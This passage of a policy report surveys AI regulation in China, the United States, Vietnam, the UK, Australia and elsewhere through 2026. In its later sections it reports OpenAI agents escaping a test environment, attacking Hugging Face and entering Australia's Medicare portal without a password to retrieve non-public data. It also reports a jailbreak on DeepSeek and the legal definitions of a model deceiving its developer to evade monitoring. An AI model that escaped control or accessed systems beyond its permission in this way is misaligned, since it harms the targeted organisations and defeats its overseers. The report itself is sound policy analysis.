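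The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 is China's first provision on AI in a national statute. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presents Article 20 as a framework for AI safety and development. The provision commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. But it gives companies no specific duty, and Inside Privacy notes that it has no implementation mechanism.

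The amended penalties matter more to companies than the AI article. According to Linklaters, the law now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual when a violation has particularly serious consequences, such as a massive data leak. For various violations, authorities can fine a company without first giving it a chance to correct the breach. They can also shut down apps and, for serious offences, close a business or revoke its licence. Because the generative AI measures refer to this law for penalties, the higher fines probably apply to chatbot providers too. However, Article 73 confirms that companies can get lighter penalties if they disclose violations or fix the harm themselves.

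Separate rules from November 2025 set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A company that runs a network in China has four hours to report an incident that exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. A full report is due within 72 hours. If thieves stole a Chinese developer's model and the direct loss exceeded 5 million yuan, the developer would have to report the theft within four hours, whereas the EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Chinese rules cover damage to networks, so they would not require a developer to report finding that its model could help design a weapon.

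The measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC and four other bodies, including the police ministry and the market regulator, wrote them for AI companions that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer-service bots and study assistants are exempt. A provider must:

- make clear that the user is talking to an AI;
- avoid content that encourages self-harm, and designs that foster emotional dependence or manipulate users into harmful decisions;
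- never offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and get a parent's consent before serving children under 14;
- step in when a user shows extreme distress, if necessary by calling an emergency contact;
- send the provincial regulator a safety assessment after a major technical change, or once the service passes a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

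The cabinet caps fines in departmental measures that protect life and health at 200,000 yuan, so any larger fine has to come from a statute. Evidence of the rules in operation is modest, and the clearest sign is that one human-like AI service completed its filing in September or October.

Measures on AI ethics review also took effect in spring 2026, in March according to Legal 500 and in April according to Xiaotong Sun's essay for the University of Turku. Ten departments, led by the industry ministry, now require universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI to set up ethics committees. Three kinds of project need a further review by government-appointed experts: human-machine fusion systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems in dangerous settings. Unlike the generative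 AI measures, these rules apply to research on systems the public cannot use. Legal 500 lists the supervising authorities but mentions no fine. The industry ministry is still testing the system through a pilot in ten provinces and municipalities.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns, in which local offices look for the same violations at the same time. In April 2026 it started one against AI products that had skipped the filing, filtered content poorly, used badly managed training data or left out labels. 植德律师事务所 reports that by 6 July regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed over 6 million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets.

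These figures come from the regulator, and they don't separate the products it closed from those it only told to make corrections among the 14,000. They still show far more activity than in the EU, where the AI Office has sent about thirty companies requests for information, or in South Korea, where the ministry has fined nobody. Platforms also changed their practices. Huawei added a check on filings and labels to its app store, and the model developer MiniMax (稀宇) blocked users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. The second phase covers impersonation, violent and vulgar content, paid posting networks and harm to minors.

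The CAC has not reported a case in this campaign of a developer failing to control a dangerous model. The nearest examples are the viruses and phishing tools that MiniMax blocked.

### Standards, agents and the safety framework

Chinese authorities have addressed severe AI risks mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 15 September 2025, which the national computer emergency response centre produced under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as an "instruction manual" with more than thirty measures. The framework covers AI that spreads knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. Its remedies include emergency shutdown switches and ways to restore earlier versions of a model.

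China's national standards are mandatory if their code is GB and voluntary if it is GB/T. GB 45438-2025, which sets out how AI-generated content must be labeled, is mandatory. But companies can't easily ignore a voluntary standard that regulators use to judge their applications, and the clearest example is the standard for chatbot testing. The safety framework isn't tied to the filing process in this way.

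China has a policy on AI agents but no binding rules specific to them. In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, published opinions on how companies should develop agents. The opinions call for a clear line between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission and decisions the agent may make alone. Seven technical documents published the same year, on how agents identify themselves and work together, are also guidance. The older measures still apply to what an agent generates or recommends, so the spring campaign could include agents.

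### Sorting the duties by purpose

The table sorts the main binding duties into content control, consumer protection, and prevention of severe harm, such as that from weapons, loss of control or large-scale accidents.

| Measure | Content control | Consumer protection | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions (2022) | Filing for services that can sway opinion | Off switch, fair prices | None |
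| Deep-synthesis provisions (2023) | Filtering, labels, real-name checks | Consent for cloned faces and voices | None |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Socialist values, filtering, filing | Privacy, complaints, protection of minors | None explicit |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Visible and hidden labels | Some protection against fraud | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Removal of illegal content | Data protection | General network security |
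| Ethics review (2026) | Expert review of opinion-shaping models | Checks for bias | Expert review of highly autonomous systems |
| Human-like services (2026) | Bans on harmful content | Limits on dependence and manipulation | Intervention when a user is at risk of self-harm |

Most of the duties are in the first two columns, so most Chinese AI rules are binding but do not count as safety rules. The rules on human-like services do count as an added safety rule, because they aim to prevent deaths and serious psychological harm from what a system can do. They are also close to consumer law, just as the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images is close to a content rule.

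The ethics review is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. It covers autonomy and applies before release. But it has no compute threshold, and an expert panel reviews a highly autonomous system only if the system is meant for settings that pose safety or health risks. A general model that can find software vulnerabilities might need review only because it can also influence public opinion.

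### Is the filing a safety test?

A Chinese company must test its chatbot against numerical thresholds and submit the results to a regulator before the public can use it, which supports the view that the filing amounts to real pre-release testing. By contrast, an EU provider can put a model with systemic risk on the market without the Commission's approval, and American developers choose whether to let the government vet their models. The Chinese regulator also runs its own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot.

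The 2024 version of the testing document also covers some frontier risks. Under a general clause, providers should watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Because the list of test risks is in a technical standard, the authorities could add questions about weapons without a new law. They already have the staff and legal power to require answers.

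The opposing argument is that the process mainly protects the party-state. A service needs a filing if it can influence public opinion, regardless of how capable its model is, so a small public chatbot that writes poems is covered while a far more capable model inside a laboratory is not. Of the 31 risks in the 2024 document, eight concern socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image, and another nine concern discrimination. None concerns weapons design or loss of control, so although a general clause mentions those dangers, no test checks for them. According to the Financial Times, many of the officials' questions also concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

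The notice on filed services from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) carries two names, one for a state agency and the other for the office of the Communist Party's commission on cybersecurity and information technology. *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how companies design and run AI systems.

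In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on tests of models from DeepSeek, which runs one of China's most popular chatbots. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre had reason to make a Chinese rival look bad, and it tested a downloaded copy without the filters of the public service. But anyone can download the same copy, so the filters make little difference to a criminal who wants help with an attack.

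China's filing requirement is a serious test before release, which the EU and South Korea don't have. The test mostly serves political control, but it also reduces some harms to ordinary users, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory answers. In its current form, it is a weak safety rule for frontier models. The duty begins when a company offers a service to the public, so it would not have prevented anything like July's escape from OpenAI's test environment.

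### The AI law that China shelved and revived

The State Council said in 2023 that it would work on a general AI law, and its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan replaced that entry with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. By October 2025, the law had stalled and the government was moving to a more flexible framework, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

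The new wording came a few months after Trump revoked the Biden order, but this timing is weak evidence that China was following Washington. The change cancelled a plan without removing any duty, and in the same year the government added the labelling measures and amended the Cybersecurity Law.

In May 2026 the State Council revived the plan, promising to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and the NDRC repeated the promise in July and November. There is still no official draft. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China had no national AI statute. Scholars have published drafts, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that proposes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI, but these have no legal force.

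In the meantime, courts decide AI disputes under older laws. Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* summarises the Supreme People's Court's first guidance devoted to such cases, dated 7 September 2026. A developer that denies infringement may have to produce records of its training data and process. If a party holds key electronic data and refuses to submit it without good reason, the court can draw an adverse inference. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given claimants similar help. Under the guidance, judges should also distinguish open-source from closed models by how far their risks spread and how well the developer can control them.

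The new law could fill the gap on severe risks. On 3 November the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng described plans for safety standards covering AI models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* calls them one of the most complete sets of guidelines for preventing loss of control over increasingly powerful AI. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the standards are issued as recommendations, they will add little to the 2025 framework unless a law or the filing process makes companies follow them. Wang also promised transition periods and trial schemes for individual industries, so companies may have some time after a law passes before its duties apply.

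## State laws inside the United States

Since January 2025, only states have added binding safety rules for frontier models in the United States. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

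### Who and what SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, three months after the US Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, and the final law left out some safety and liability provisions. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

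The text of California's law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, distinguishes two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. For example, a main training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and further training of 2 × 10²⁵ total 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. Unlike South Korea, California does not also require a broad and serious potential impact. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

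Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also:

- publish a framework that explains how it measures dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft, and then follow it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days;
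- summarise its risk assessments in the report on each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

The framework resembles the one in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, but California law requires it. The EU has not settled whether the AI Act applies to models a company has not yet released, a question California avoids by requiring internal-use summaries.

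SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Each developer decides for itself which capabilities would create such a risk and what to do about them. The law does not require state approval before a release.

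### Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must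 also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. The rules do not cover disclosures to journalists, and employees in other jobs must rely on older state law.

Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a start-up below the revenue threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that section for failing to do so. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company would probably care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety promises than about the fines.

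SB 53 still passes the first four tests for divergence, and the California legislature added it after Washington had changed course.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in summer 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already agreed with its leaders, according to Davis Polk. The amendments were law by April 2026, so a narrower, less strict version of the act will apply.

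| | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
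| Applies from | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 |

Published accounts differ because they describe different stages of the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the earlier $100 million spending threshold, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the later revenue threshold and the smaller fines.

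Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the bill's changes to a clash between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. The compromise was to align the bill with California. This explains the changes better than the federal order does, because lobbying over the bill had gone on for months before Trump signed the order.

The final act is still stricter than SB 53 in places. It sets the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Developers began registering in November 2026, but the safety duties start only in January 2027, so the act does not yet pass the test of whether a duty applies.

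### Illinois and the later California laws

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Annual audits will start in 2028. They address a weakness of both SB 53 and the EU system, which mostly let companies assess themselves. How well the audits work will depend largely on who pays the auditors and what they are allowed to see.

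California also turned to outside checks in September 2026, with SB 813 and AB 1405. Early drafts of SB 813 provided for independent organisations to verify developers' safety practices, and early drafts of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors.

### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI had classified its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards its own framework required for such models. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it, and that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The dispute shows that the duty to follow a published framework has some force, but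 that a vaguely worded framework is hard to enforce. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and did not announce a case.

The July attack on Hugging Face sounds like the kind of event SB 53 was for, though it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It was excluded because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require a death, an injury or harm on the catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these.

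The fourth category comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was about hacking, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would have to prove both the deception and the increased risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the narrower law a mistake.

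Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore relied on older law. He announced an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also reports that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

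The suit makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders against the conduct, the surrender of any profits from it and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither claim seeks SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which SB 53 penalizes if those policies are part of the company's published framework.

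In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on competition law. Private groups had little choice, since only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

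Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, a Republican, joined a coalition of attorneys general that demanded answers from OpenAI and suggested it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

There is no public report of a penalty under SB 53. New York has had no safety duties to enforce yet, and Illinois has had no audits to enforce. Bonta's case shows that a state can act against a frontier developer, but its allegations are still unproven, and he could have brought it even if SB 53 did not exist.

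### What the federal government did

On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department set up the litigation task force that Trump had ordered. Besides the interstate-commerce argument, its lawyers could argue that a state law conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. They still have to persuade a judge, and they have no statute to rely on like the one Congress passed to preempt state rules on airline prices and routes, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

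The clearest federal court action was against Colorado's 2024 law, which requires developers and users of high-risk AI to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before its 30 June start date, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it allows the use of AI to increase diversity. That objection would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules on discrimination.

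Two of xAI's arguments against Colorado's law could also be used against the three frontier laws. xAI argues that Colorado's disclosure duties violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and the frontier laws also require companies to publish documents. It also argues that a state may not regulate conduct outside its borders. This argument is weaker against California, where OpenAI and several of its rivals are based, than against New York or Illinois. There is no report of a court striking down or suspending any of the three frontier laws.

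The funding conditions in Trump's order did not visibly deter California. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, and two days later the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the aim was to close a federal oversight "gap".

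Only Congress can preempt the frontier laws outright, and by mid-November it had not passed a federal frontier law to replace them. The White House's March framework was still a proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) says a bill introduced by Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, would bar federal spending on carrying out Trump's order.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute could still undo much of what the states have done.

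The timing of these state actions is the best evidence that federal pressure had limited effect. After the December order, Hochul signed the RAISE Act and its amendments, Illinois passed a law requiring audits, and California added to its rules.

### What the developers wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a federal safety agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, but this must refer to SB 1047, since Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025.

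After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it supported SB 53 and wanted it strengthened. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, and to protect models better throughout development. The monitoring requirement would cover the kind of incident that SB 53 missed. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI hopes state laws will become the basis for a national standard.

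SB 53 required little that the leading laboratories were not already doing. The legislature wrote in the law that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company can meet the reporting duty with the "system card" that most large developers already publish with a new model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", report on it honestly and don't violate it.

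SB 53 made it punishable for companies to break their safety promises and required companies that had made none to make them. Some laboratories had already made such promises, which helps explain why they accepted the law and makes it weaker evidence that states are willing to impose costs on the industry. Illinois's annual audits go further because developers will no longer be able to choose whether outsiders check their work.

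## Other countries: which legislated and which held back

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, the day before Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Italy and Kazakhstan had adopted theirs earlier that autumn. Japan and Taiwan also passed AI laws, but without penalties. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia dropped or postponed binding rules that their governments had proposed. India declined to write any, and Brazil's bill stalled between the two houses of its Congress.

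### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Italy

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 10 December 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 23 September 2025 |
| Took effect | 1 March 2026 | 18 January 2026 | 10 October 2025 |
| Main safety duty | Assess high-risk systems before use; report serious incidents | No manipulative or social-scoring systems; manage the risks of high-risk ones | Human control over AI in medicine, work and the courts |
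| Penalty | Fines set by government decree; prosecution in serious cases | Small administrative fines | One to five years in prison for harmful deepfakes |
| Frontier models | Only through products built on them | Only through products built on them | Nothing beyond the EU's AI Act |

Vietnam's law resembles the high-risk rules that the EU was postponing at the time. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. A company that sells software for reading hospital scans, for example, must classify it, check before use that it meets requirements on data, risk management and human oversight, and act if it causes a serious incident. These duties have applied to new systems since March 2026. Systems already in use have until March 2027, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law meets the tests for an added binding safety rule, though the size of the penalties depends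 on decrees rather than the statute. Vietnam adopted the law while negotiating with the United States over tariffs.

Kazakhstan's list of banned AI uses comes largely from the EU and includes systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Companies must also tell people when content is AI-generated. The bans matter more than the fines, which are negligible for a large developer.

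Neither Vietnam nor Kazakhstan set a compute threshold or imposed duties on model developers like those in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Their rules would apply to the developer of a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon only to the extent that the finished product fell into a regulated category. These laws are evidence that countries kept regulating AI products, but they add nothing on frontier safety.

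Italy was the first EU member state to pass a national AI law. The law sets a prison sentence for people who spread AI-altered images, video or voices without consent and cause unjust harm. This is mostly a content rule, and it applies to users more than developers. The law also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and names the national authorities that supervise the AI Act. It expressly creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond the EU's, so counting Italy as a separate case of divergence would count the AI Act twice.

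### Japan and Taiwan: laws without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* calls it "a light touch regulation" that encourages companies to cooperate with government safety measures. But the Act words this cooperation as a duty, so it arguably passes the first test, and it has been in full effect since September 2025. It is much weaker on safety, because its main purpose is to promote research and use, and it does not require companies to test or secure their models.

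Japan's law clearly fails the test of punishment. According to Simpson, the government can publish the names of companies that use AI to violate human rights. A well-known company might fear that publicity more than South Korea's small fines, but publicity alone does not meet the test. The naming power also concerns rights violations, which would not obviously include a developer's neglect of its model's hacking abilities.

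Taiwan's legislature passed its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it in January 2026. Most of it applies to the government. It sets principles such as safety, privacy and transparency, directs the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop a way to classify AI risks, and gives agencies two years to bring their own rules into line with the Act. It sets no penalties for companies, so it fails the test of punishment, and for most private developers it also fails the test of a legal duty. Agencies could still write binding rules based on the risk classification, and those would count as added rules if they aimed at serious harm.

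### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have passed most of the tests. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The government later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems as well.

The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills. This happened two weeks before Trump took office, so it was not a response to his revocation of the Biden order. Critics had attacked the bill for years for its vague definitions and for leaving too much to later regulations.

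The new government's decision not to revive it is better evidence of American influence, because American policy was part of the official reason. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits. He also argued that Canada could do little alone while the United States and China did not want constraints.

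### The United Kingdom

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. It has not introduced a frontier AI bill, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed none.

Press reports in February 2025, citing Labour sources, linked the UK AI bill's delay to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration and avoid putting off AI companies. A few months later, ministers gave a different reason, saying they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Both explanations may be true. Copyright is one of the most contentious questions in British AI policy, so including it was bound to take longer, and a government worried about Washington's reaction would not have minded the delay.

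The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access among ten gaps. It also lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting, required safety evidence before a release, controls on training and internal use, a power to stop a dangerous system, and protection for whistleblowers. The EU and California already have rules on several of these. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

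### India and Brazil

India never had a serious frontier AI bill to withdraw. Its government told parliament in 2023 that it was not planning an AI law. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested models, then dropped the demand within two weeks after start-ups and investors protested. The ministry concluded in its November 2025 governance guidelines that existing laws could handle most risks and that a separate statute was not needed for now. The government presents this as a choice in favour of innovation. It had taken the same position while Biden was president, so US policy after January 2025 does little to explain it.

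In February 2026, India added binding rules that require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, and faster removal of illegal content. Like China's labelling measures, these are content rules.

Brazil came closer to an EU-style law. The Senate approved Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024. The bill would ban some uses of AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, add duties for powerful general-purpose models, and set fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of revenue. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in 2025 but had not voted by the end of that year, and deputies also faced a general election in October 2026. One of the main disputes was over payment for copyrighted works used in training.

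Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in the summer of 2025, and his administration opened a trade investigation that included Brazil's digital rules. His stated grievances were the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and the treatment of American social media companies. This pressure gave deputies reason to be cautious about any law on American technology, but the documented disputes over the bill are domestic. Brazil is better counted as undecided than as having given up.

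### Australia sets aside its guardrails

Australia is the only country in this group that planned binding rules, dropped them and then promised stricter ones for frontier developers. In September 2024 the Australian Government consulted on *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), its proposal for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, wanted to put the guardrails in a standalone act. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, explains that they would have placed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on companies that provide or use AI in high-impact settings. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) points out that the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate.

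In January 2025 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, said the government was in "the final stages" of its plan for mandatory AI guardrails. By May it had paused the plan. Labor won that month's election, but Husic lost his post in a factional deal and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing all work on the guardrails. Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) reports that the commission wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, after a search for gaps in current law.

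The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), published on 2 December, did not include the guardrails. Ministers argued that Australia already had strong, "largely technology-neutral" laws, and that relying on them was flexible, used the expertise of existing regulators, and would give businesses confidence to adopt AI. Their reasons did not include the United States or Trump. The plan also announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

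After he left the ministry, Husic gave a different explanation, telling the television programme *Four Corners* that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump" (ABC News, 2026). He said Australia was already drawing criticism from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws and chose to avoid another fight. Ayres disputes this account.

As a dismissed minister, Husic had reason to blame others for the failure of his project. However, Riley reported the pause and the same cause in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* in May 2025, when Husic was apparently still in office. That makes it less likely that Husic invented the explanation afterwards. It also weakens Fraser's suggestion that the change of minister alone ended the guardrails process, which he writes "evaporated" after Husic's replacement. Washington probably contributed to the pause in early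 2025. The Productivity Commission and a minister who preferred existing law then gave the government reasons to make the pause permanent that would have mattered under any US president.

Critics doubted the new approach. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls reliance on older statutes "a structural gamble", because nobody would be responsible for risks that cut across privacy, competition and national security. It also warns that Australia was waiting while others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, sped up, though neither was doing so at national level. Fraser notes that the Safety Institute received A$29.9 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year, which is very little for testing frontier models. The government also spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up an expert advisory body on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026.

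### The turn of July 2026

On 15 July 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his government would legislate national AI standards early in 2027 and create an Office of AI in his department. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes his warning against handing control of national security to "foreign monopolies".

Frontier safety was a minor part of the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. The announcement is mostly about data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and about artists' control over whether companies train AI on their work. Ministers followed it with a list of consumer safety priorities, most of which were old plans, according to Fraser. In August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI. By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian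 government website, but nobody in the government knew.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a senator's request. An internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without a password.

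| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
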